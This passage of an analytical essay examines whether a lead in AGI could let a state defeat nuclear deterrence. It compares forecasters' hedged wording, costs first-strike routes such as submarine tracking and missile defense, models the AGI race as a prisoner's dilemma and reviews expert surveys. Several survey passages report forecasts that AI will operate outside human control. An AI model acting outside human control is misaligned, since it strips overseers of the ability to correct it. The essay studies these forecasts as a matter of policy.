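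### "Could conceivably", and a story in the present tense

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are as tentative as anyone at RAND about whether superintelligence would deliver a superweapon. In their March 2025 paper, they wrote that it "could conceivably" do so. They use firm language only about how governments would react out of fear.

The difference is plainest in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the strategy to general readers. According to the article, a country on the verge of superintelligence "would amount to a national security emergency for its rivals". If China got there first, American security "would be deeply and existentially threatened", whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. Rivals "might" then threaten sabotage. The article's prediction that such mutual threats will become the default regime is an actual forecast of how states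 will behave. It could come true even if superintelligence never found submarines, because rivals would only have to fear that it might.

*AI 2027* is harder to classify. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published it as a scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain wants to win two arms races at once, against China and against other American firms.

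In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence loyal to the company's leaders and to senior government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity". The main obstacle is a less capable Chinese superintelligence. The contest is then between two AI systems, and the winner is a small committee that holds power over Americans as well as foreigners, so "the first state dominates its rivals" describes the outcome poorly.

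A story in the present tense doesn't need "might", so readers can't tell from its grammar how likely the writers think the events are. Pavel and colleagues at RAND addressed this by warning that their scenarios were "perhaps unlikely". A scenario with a year in its title, such as *AI 2027*, is easier to take for a prediction. Pruet and his co-authors restore the modal verb when they summarize *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay, writing that both works examined how rapid progress "could" give a nation with a small lead a decisive advantage.

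### Firm dates for AI, vaguer ones for dominance

The AI community's reputation for confidence comes largely from the dates it predicts, most of which are for the arrival of very capable AI. In January 2026, Amodei saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. He wrote that if the trend in AI's abilities continued, AI would surpass people at nearly every task within a few years at most, but that the trend was not certain to continue.

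Early in the same essay he warns that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". The warning can't apply to his dates, because "a very strong chance" is a statement of likelihood. It fits the risks he describes later much better, including the failure of nuclear deterrence. His dates are therefore not evidence that he expects military dominance, which he declined to forecast.

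Amodei's predicted dates have moved later as time has passed. His "one to two years" in January 2026 meant early 2027 to early 2028. In June, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if existing trends lasted "only a year or two longer", which meant mid-2027 to mid-2028. Aschenbrenner hedges the date in his military chapter, writing "~2027?". He sounds surer of what superintelligence would do than of when AGI will come, as does Mitre.

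Fewer forecasts give a date for the nuclear step, and those dates are later. Pimpale writes that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research "could" cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a lead in AI might then build so much so cheaply that a counterforce strike, an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, would become "a realistic possibility". If AGI arrives in 2027 and Pimpale is right, that possibility would come about eight years after AGI. Amodei also notes that many consequences of powerful AI may come a few years after the technology does.

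A longer essay, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes the condition more explicit. It argues that first strikes become feasible "if" AI can make large space infrastructure dramatically cheaper and accelerate military research. The essay puts the fall in costs at "orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold, while the article puts it at tenfold. That difference could determine whether a system is affordable. Pimpale assesses technical feasibility, not politics, so the essay leaves open whether any leader would order the attack. It also considers only the United States and China.

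Aschenbrenner is also unsure who will have the lead. By default he expects Western laboratories to stay well ahead. But he also sees a clear path for China to build larger computing clusters than America's and steal the algorithms, and he expects this to happen unless the laboratories tighten their security very soon. When he writes "will", he is describing what superintelligence would do for whoever leads, and he never predicts that the leader will be the United States.

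### AI writers who doubt it

Some writers close to AI development give nuclear deterrence more weight than AGI in their account of the race. LawAI, an AI law research organization, describes two possibilities in a commentary. If AGI doesn't disrupt nuclear deterrence, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". If AGI does threaten deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, and everyone will be in danger regardless of who won. LawAI doesn't assign a probability to either possibility.

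*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on a forum where AI safety researchers debate, is even more skeptical, and much of its argument resembles Fearon's. It lists several obstacles to defeating retaliation, including that a rival would have years to build more warheads while a missile shield was being built.

Defense writers can sound more alarmed than the people who build the technology. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, says the risks of runaway AI "may come to loom" over policymakers even more suffocatingly than nuclear annihilation did in the Cold War. The claim is hedged with "may", but few people at RAND would choose the comparison. A reader who didn't know the sources might well attribute this passage to the AI community and the OpenAI paper to a think tank.

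### What the advice implies

Forecasters' recommendations can show more confidence than their wording does, since expensive or risky measures make sense only if the danger they address is fairly probable. Judged by his recommendations, Aschenbrenner is the most confident of the group. He wants the United States to lock down its AI laboratories, build the largest computing clusters at home, put AI companies to work for the military, and keep a lead of about two years. He thinks an early treaty on AI safety is "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily.

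Once it is clear that America will win, he would offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on the technology's spread. He expects the Chinese leadership to agree because "they'll know they won't win". But a government with submarines that could still destroy American cities would have less reason to believe that, and could hold out for better terms. The plan works best if the nuclear step has already succeeded, or if Beijing believes it soon will.

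But Aschenbrenner has a second argument for a long lead that doesn't depend on dominance. A developer with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make sure its systems were safe, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. Someone who thought nuclear deterrence would last forever could still accept this argument, so even Aschenbrenner's advice is imperfect evidence of how sure he is about dominance.

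The best-known call for a government AGI project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, which criticizes the comparison, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Because the commission is a government body, the most expensive recommendation in the debate can't be treated as characteristic of the AI community. Under the strategy that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, such a crash program would also provoke sabotage.

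Hendrycks and his co-authors can recommend threatening sabotage and still write "could conceivably" without contradicting themselves, because the recommendation doesn't require certainty that superintelligence means domination. Sabotage that would work is worth attempting when the chance of being dominated exceeds the harm from the resulting conflict divided by the harm from domination. This is the same comparison of expected harms that justifies contingency plans. If domination would be five times as bad as the conflict, the threshold is 20 percent, the bottom of the "unlikely" band on the intelligence agencies' scale. The ratio is invented, but it shows that a government could rationally attack a data center to prevent something it thought probably wouldn't happen.

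The comparison also explains why the speed of progress matters so much to both sides. Pruet and colleagues reason that a state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI come gradually, but has a stronger incentive to attack first if they come abruptly. Here, different forecasts lead to different advice. Mazarr, who expects a thousand small steps, wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who take a sudden jump seriously, want the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattacks.

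The rest of their program overlaps with RAND's. The Time article recommends tracking AI chips as strictly as uranium and making more of them in the United States, because dependence on Taiwan is a "glaring vulnerability". Both measures would be useful in many futures, including ones where nobody builds superintelligence, and making more chips domestically is a form of resilience.

Amodei's policy advice is a weaker guide to his forecasts than one might expect. In January he called blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China perhaps the most important measure, but he adds in a footnote that he would oppose the sales even if powerful AI were much further off. He also urges nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure, which would be pointless if he thought deterrence could not be preserved.

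Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development, at least in emphasis. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He thought only a slight moderation was possible, in which democracies denied chips to autocracies and used the time gained to work on safety. In September he wrote that "we must slow the pace", and hoped that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risks. He still wants to preserve the American lead, and he wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments only as far as that is possible.

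Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently, and concluded that no agreement would hold. Amodei's willingness to try for one suggests that he is less sure a lead of a few months would be decisive. He may also have become more afraid of losing control of AI than of losing the race. His essays support either reading.

The OpenAI paper makes the most modest requests. Pruet and his co-authors want large studies of how much AI accelerates science, and two new statistics. National Inference Compute would measure how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain. Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long a government takes to bring computing power online for a national purpose after deciding to do so. Like RAND's contingency plans, these studies and statistics are cheap enough to justify at almost any probability of dominance.

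### The nuclear step, side by side

The AI community deserves its reputation for confidence when it predicts that powerful AI will arrive soon and that whoever has a large lead in it would defeat conventional forces. Among the AI writers in the table below, only Aschenbrenner describes disarming a nuclear power as "likely". The others describe it only as possible, and none of the eight entries includes a percentage.

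The last column gives the nearest term on the intelligence agencies' scale, but only Aschenbrenner's and Fearon's wording has one. Taken literally, their phrases could mean probabilities as close as 55 and 45 percent. The two writers are probably much further apart, since they also write "no contest" and "will not", and they make different assumptions about how well the defender has prepared.

| Text | Wording on the nuclear step | Date or condition | Nearest term on the scale |
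|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | "It seems likely" that superintelligence could take out a nuclear deterrent | AGI in "~2027?", then a lead of a couple of years | Likely, 55–80% |
| Hendrycks and co-authors, March 2025 | Superintelligence "could conceivably" deliver a superweapon | One state gets superintelligence first | None |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent" | Powerful AI, with "a decent chance" of it in 1–2 years | None |
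| Pruet and colleagues, February 2026 | "Consider a world" where AI speeds up submarine detection | 2030 to 2040, inside the hypothetical | None |
| Pimpale, 2026 | Counterforce strikes could become "a realistic possibility" | Mid-2030s, if AI makes military hardware far cheaper | None |
| Mitre, March 2025 | AGI "might enable" a wonder weapon; his example is a cyberattack | No date for the weapon | None, and no claim about nuclear forces |
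| Fearon, September 2025 | An end to nuclear vulnerability is "not likely" | Defender has deployed its forces to survive an attack | Unlikely, 20–45% |
| Mazarr, undated | The danger of disarming superweapons is "not so great" | Progress comes in many small steps | None |

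## What strategic and technical analysis supports

Several of the writers in that table explain how a state might disarm a nuclear power or why the attempt would fail. Lalwani, speaking with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, lists three ways to do it. The attacker could find and destroy every weapon before the rival launches it. It could disable the command, control and communications network that carries the order to launch. Or it could build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever the rival fires back.

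The sensors, tiny drones and mass-produced interceptors on Aschenbrenner's list mostly fit the first and third routes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit him as one of the few commentators to address the question explicitly. But he offers examples rather than designs, and Pimpale has gone further in turning such ideas into a plan.

### The case that AI makes a first strike affordable

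Pimpale thinks expense, not physics, has kept nuclear arsenals safe. He lists six things an attacker must do at once:

1. Stop the rival from launching on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors detect an attack but before anything has landed.
2. Find and sink its missile submarines.
3. Find and hit its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy its missile silos.
5. Intercept whatever survives.
6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all.

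To show how AI could help, he compares the price of a missile with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defense is not worth building, because the rival can always add missiles more cheaply. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival, without such AI, still paid $1 million per missile, building interceptors would make sense.

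That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor level with the missile, at $1 million. His longer essay puts the accuracy of today's American interceptors at 55 percent. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, the defense needs six shots for a 99 percent chance of stopping one warhead. Those six shots would cost $6 million at $1 million per interceptor, or $600,000 at $100,000 each. Ten decoys that the defense can't tell from the warhead would raise even the lower figure to $6.6 million. Better accuracy or a way to recognize decoys would help, but a tenfold cut in cost does not reverse the advantage by itself.

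Even the tenfold figure is hard to reach by automating office work. Pimpale supports this claim with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales take 21 to 22 percent, and making and delivering the product takes the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the work in the first two categories at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of about two at one company and three at the other. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly, launch operations and materials, by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

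Pimpale answers that much of the price of purchased parts is also engineering labor. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He expects even bigger savings on military hardware, whose makers pay for security clearances and extra paperwork. He may be right that the savings would be large, but his article has no calculation that adds up to ten.

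Pimpale considers the most feasible strike to be a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port. The hard parts would be finding the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else before the rival could respond. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that moving submarines can leave on the surface, and laser satellites would search the top 200 meters of water in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the rival's leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a response. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would target any missiles the rival still launched. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop this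 capability in two to five years.

The AI in his scenario does office work and engineering quickly, around the clock and in large quantities, but it need not be superintelligent. This makes his case harder to dismiss than Aschenbrenner's, which depends on machines that nobody can yet describe.

### Seawater, decoys and launch orders

Submarines are the hardest part of the first route. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Winter-Levy notes that the oceans are getting noisier while submarines get quieter, and that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. But a country would still have to spread enormous numbers of sensors and drones across tens of millions of square miles, including waters the rival patrols.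 Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Pimpale's satellites get around part of this problem, because a submerged submarine can still leave a wake on the surface. He acknowledges, though, that wakes are detectable only in certain conditions and that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily. The rival can also respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, or by keeping its submarines close to home, as Russia and China generally do. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that the two countries could put their submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow, though satellites could still track them.

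Mobile launchers look like a better target for AI, because finding them means sorting through more satellite images than human analysts can handle. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could shrink the area an attacker has to bombard by orders of magnitude. But the rival can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy launchers or driving the real ones faster, and in a crisis it can shoot at the satellites.

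Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon reports it, Geist argues that no AI could solve the sensor-fusion problem that a disarming strike would require solving, which is to combine many imperfect readings into one reliable picture of where every weapon is. He bases the argument on results in theoretical computer science, and thinks even quantum computers might not be enough. Geist and his colleague Alvin Moon have since proposed a framework for identifying such limits on AGI, using physics and computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

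Results of this kind typically show that no method can find exact answers to every version of a problem in a reasonable time, but people solve many such problems well enough with approximations. An attacker would need an extremely good approximation, since one missed submarine could destroy several of its cities. This is a reason to expect the task to be difficult, but it doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Winter-Levy, who is on Geist's side of the debate, says he doesn't know if he would go that far.

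Geist's argument about deception doesn't depend on the computer science. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, praises its idea of "fog-of-war machines" and reports his view that weapons can keep escaping detection through mobility and ambiguity even as sensors improve. Lin's (2025) review of the same book is headed "More Data Is Not the Answer". Iskander Rehman, who researched his Modern War Institute essay while at RAND, suggests that AI could help the side that is hiding by splicing fake images into a satellite feed or steering underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. He expects the advantage to pass back and forth between hiders and finders. That seems right if both sides have good AI. A country that has fallen far behind could still use netting and dummy trucks, but it probably couldn't put a convincing forgery into its enemy's satellite feed.

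The second route is to attack the people and machines that launch the weapons, rather than the weapons themselves. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, but also the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Salib point out that nobody can hack the weapons directly, because they aren't networked, but the systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 meters underground.

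Cutting off headquarters might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the country is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A successful hack would therefore be more likely to give the attacker time than to disarm the rival. Pimpale also thinks outright hacking of early-warning systems is unlikely, but he expects AI that finds software flaws to help cause confusion and delay.

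The third route, missile defense, is very expensive today. Winter-Levy mentions a price of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The United States could easily afford the system at a tenth of that price, but it still couldn't stop Russia's missiles. A rival facing a perfect shield could also stop relying on missiles. Fearon suggests it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance, the way traffickers bring in drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. Goldstein and Salib describe a threat that requires no delivery, in which a weaker state detonates a hidden stockpile and counts on the resulting nuclear winter to harm everyone. Few would believe such a threat until the state had nothing left to lose.

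Fearon's main objection applies to all three routes. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as intended during an attack that nobody can rehearse on the real target, so he doesn't see how an AI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. An attacker could test some of the pieces, for instance by trying its tracking system on its own submarines or practicing intercepts of its own missiles. But it couldn't test whether its list of targets was complete, or whether everything would work at the same moment against an enemy trying to prevent it.

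Leaders would know this, so Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust the machine. Winter-Levy adds that states don't always use the power they have, as the United States showed when it alone had atomic bombs. He also notes that technological dominance did not achieve American aims in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

### Three hundred launchers

A simple calculation shows how demanding a disarming strike is. Suppose a country has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three survive. The chance that none does is

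0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99.9 percent, the chance that none survives is about 74 percent. For a 95 percent chance of complete success, the attacker could afford only about one failure in 5,800 attempts.

Establishing that kind of reliability would take thousands of trials. To be 95 percent confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker would need about 3,000 consecutive realistic tests without a failure. For a failure rate below one in 5,800, the attacker would need more than 17,000.

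Pimpale would rely on missile defense to intercept warheads fired by launchers that survive the first strike. If each launcher holds one warhead and the defense stops 90 percent of those fired, a strike that destroys 99 percent of launchers is as good as one that destroys 99.9 percent without missile defense. A surviving submarine is a much bigger problem because it can carry many warheads. If one escapes with 200, a defense with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead would let two through on average and have about a 13 percent chance of stopping them all.

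Real failures would not be independent, though. Launchers share roads, camouflage and communications, and the attacker would probably rely on the same AI to find them all. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has a trick that protects 60 of its 300 launchers, and that otherwise it loses them all. The average number of survivors is still three, but the chance of destroying every launcher is now 95 percent instead of 5, and failure means facing 60 launchers instead of a handful.

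Correlation therefore weakens the argument that a plan with thousands of steps is almost bound to fail somewhere, because the number of steps matters less if one very capable system gets most of them right together. But it strengthens the argument about testing. Nearly all the risk now comes from a trick the attacker doesn't know about, and practice against known targets can't show how likely that is. A president told that the chance of success is 95 percent should therefore ask how the 5 percent chance of failure was estimated.

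What counts as success also depends on how much damage a leader will accept. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. According to the theory of mutual assured destruction, which most academics favor, destroying 90 percent of an arsenal hardly matters, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. The other school, damage limitation, has long guided American policy. Its supporters think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so weapons that reduce retaliation are worth having even if they can't prevent it.

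In the first example, where the chances are independent, the probability that no more than five launchers survive is about 92 percent. The strike would therefore probably succeed by the standard of a leader who will accept five missiles in retaliation, but would almost certainly fail by the standard of one who will accept none. Better sensors cannot settle which leader is right, and Winter-Levy calls the question political, not technological.

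Damage limitation is the confident side's best argument for a partial advantage. A state that could cut retaliation from 300 weapons to five might be able to coerce its rival more effectively without ever firing. But the rival could still threaten to use those five. Fearon compares war in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A government fighting for its survival is likely to accept more risk than a rival that merely wants to remove it.

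### Whether rivals can adapt in time

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened rival adapts. If the advantage grows faster, the rival will be vulnerable for a time. Pimpale and Winter-Levy both expect the rival to respond, and the attacker to respond in turn. Pimpale thinks the attacker would win this exchange because better AI would let it redesign its systems faster. Winter-Levy thinks the rival would usually stay safe because it only has to create doubt, often by cheap means.

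The Cold War gives some support to both caution and confidence. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green showing that from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realize. The submarines were noisy, they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and Moscow was slow to adapt. A nuclear superpower can evidently leave itself exposed for years, and Pimpale's program needs only two to five. But by Winter-Levy's account, the United States never came close enough to attempt a splendid first strike.

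Speed also depends on what the rival can see. Filling the ocean with sensors and putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit would be hard to hide, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker might pass off orbiting weapons as a data center in space. A rival that noticed could respond with tunnels and decoys, which he says it could build relatively quickly. Software is much less visible, so if a state suddenly became far better at analyzing the data it already collects, its rival might never know. Winter-Levy thinks this could open larger windows of vulnerability. But better analysis would only find the rival's weapons. Destroying them would mostly require hardware, which takes longer to build and is easier to spot.

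Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff could change the analysis. It would leave the rival almost no time to respond, but it would also leave the attacker very little time to build anything. Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind the technology by an unknowable amount. Pimpale argues in his longer essay that even infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up research, because it would have to wait for people to run experiments.

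Adapting would create new dangers. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a nervous government might give more people launch authority, in case an AI-guided drone killed the president, or build a system that launches automatically unless someone repeatedly cancels. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Horowitz (2026) finds that states appear less likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed when they are confident in their second-strike forces. This fits Mueller's point that fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if the strike is unrealistic.

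### How much to assume about AGI

Fearon complains that arguments about AGI can turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, if AGI could hack a rival's launch network, the rival could disconnect the network from everything else. Someone could then suppose that AGI can brainwash the people who run it. Fearon has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if it happened. He argues that if AGI can do anything physics allows, no policy can protect against it, and racing to get it first would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

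He instead proposes limits on what AI can do. An AI can't predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It can't predict whether a war will break out in two years, because too much depends on events nobody can observe. And even if it designs a brilliant drone swarm, the swarm can't be fielded until factories and armed forces have made thousands of small decisions about it, often while disagreeing with one another.

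Pimpale doesn't mention Fearon, but his argument works as a reply. He relies on known technologies that are currently too expensive or too slow to deploy, and assumes only that AI makes engineering cheap, so nobody could accuse him of making up the rules as he goes. His argument makes much of the dispute about costs and construction times, which people can check as the hardware gets built. It doesn't answer Fearon's point about testing, because cheaper satellites don't make the attack any easier to rehearse.

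Skeptics also make generous assumptions, usually in the defender's favor. Fearon writes that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make a launch network's communications impenetrable. That is a guess about ingenuity, much like the ones he criticizes. Goldstein and Salib try to avoid both underrating how much AI could change things, which they think is the most common mistake in discussions of AI, and imagining machines that can do anything, which they rank second. They conclude that Aschenbrenner could be right but that this is "far from obvious".

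### What arriving first is worth

Even if nuclear deterrence holds, the leader in AI would gain something, though much less than the power to dictate terms to a disarmed rival. Goldstein and Salib expect it to do much better in proxy wars, where nuclear threats aren't credible because too little is at stake. If the United States lost the race, they write, it would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory. Fearon thinks early users of AGI might be able to seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also guesses that AGI would favor defenders once several countries had it, since attackers have to cross open ground.

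The size of the prize helps determine whether racing for it is rational. RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this choice as a game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

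A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. Doing so pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

In that case the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but if both accelerate, both end up worse off than if neither had. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game. Each prefers the baseline pace if it expects the other to keep to it, and accelerates otherwise.

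Suppose, using invented numbers, that *x* is 0.3, *B* is 20 and *c* is 10. If arriving first is worth 100, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is more than 10, so both countries race. Each then has an expected payoff of 50, compared with 60 if both had kept to the baseline pace. If arriving first is worth only 50, the left-hand side is 6, and restraint can hold.

The model takes the value of arriving first as an input, so it can't show whether AGI would bring dominance. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner will enter a huge difference between *A* and *B* and conclude that both countries will race, while someone who agrees with Fearon can enter a small one and conclude that they might not. Abraham and colleagues also define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, which Mazarr, who describes a thousand small steps, would not accept. They assume that both governments see the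 same benefits and risks, but acknowledge that real governments may not and that coming second might be better.

In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI while they wait. If these returns are higher at the baseline pace, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the interim returns then matter more. Two people who agree about submarines and missile defense could therefore still disagree about whether restraint is possible if one expects AGI next year and the other in 2040.

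## What experts say when asked: surveys and crisis exercises

People's advice depends partly on how soon they expect AGI, so it matters how common each expectation is. Essays and reports are a poor guide to that, because their authors chose whether to write and what to leave out. In a survey, many people answer the same question, including officials who seldom publish. In a crisis exercise, participants also have to recommend what the government should do.

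### How the definition moves the date

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have forecast unusually well in the past. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April and May 2026 round, which at least 264 experts and superforecasters answered. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

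The definition of AGI sets a very high bar. The AI has to be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It also can't cost more than five times as much to run as human labor. An AI that was better than any living engineer or hacker but a mediocre trial lawyer would not count. A system that a government kept secret would not count either, nor would one that cost ten times as much as the people it replaced, even though a defense ministry might be willing to pay that much. A state could therefore have whatever military advantage such AI offers years before the panel agreed that AGI existed.

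The 2050 date is also easy to misread. It applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts are not giving even odds of AGI by 2050. Their median answers imply about 40 percent:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

The median expert gave a conditional probability of 25 percent before 2039 and 75 percent before 2065. The same multiplication gives 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, reaching 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

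In the same round, experts gave an average chance of 35 percent that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's. That is well above the 20 percent for AGI by 2039, so they apparently think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. Such a world might already have the cheap engineering that Pimpale's first strike depends on.

An older survey shows how much wording matters. In the fall of 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, the year that Pavel and colleagues at RAND quoted. They gave the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Because a job consists of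 tasks, the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The estimates also change quickly. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given in 2022.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every possible task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | All occupations become fully automatable | 2116 |
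| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI outperforms top professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| 111 US national security practitioners, 2026 | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |

### Security practitioners expect AGI sooner

The security practitioners in the table's last row give earlier dates for AGI than we would expect if defense organizations hedged because their people think it is far away. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers to more than 70 questions from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which surveyed them between April 30 and July 15. Most of the 111 respondents had worked in the US government, for a median of ten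 years. Their median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty of them said AGI would never lead to it.

Part of the 18-year gap between these practitioners and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts must come from the definitions. The practitioners only had to imagine AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence, whatever it cost and whoever had access to it. Some of the rest probably comes from who was surveyed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and referrals, and they warn that their sample may lean toward people who already consider AI an important policy issue. More than half of the respondents named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. Practitioners with no particular interest in AI were less likely to be invited, and they might have given later dates.

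The Forecasting Research Institute's experts don't represent the AI community alone, either. In its *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round on science and medicine, 97 of the 277 experts were research staff at policy think tanks, compared with 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI lab leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. Lab leaders therefore expect superintelligence much sooner than most of the panel does, and security officials who follow AI are closer to the lab leaders on timing than the panel is.

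These medians don't deserve much trust. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and concludes that every group had shortened its timelines in recent years and that none of their forecasts seemed especially reliable.

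Survey results can be distorted when people put them into words. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the launch event, Tkeshelashvili describes respondents as "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". An official who heard only that description would come away with a very different forecast from the one respondents gave. Their median probability was 33 percent, which counts as "unlikely" on the intelligence agencies' scale, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Most respondents did see a substantial risk, since 87 percent put the probability at 10 percent or more.

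### No survey of the nuclear step

A non-exhaustive search found no surveys that asked security scholars, officials or AI researchers whether the first state with AGI would dominate its rivals, or whether nuclear retaliation would remain possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions the institute's round on security and geopolitics, which may come closer.

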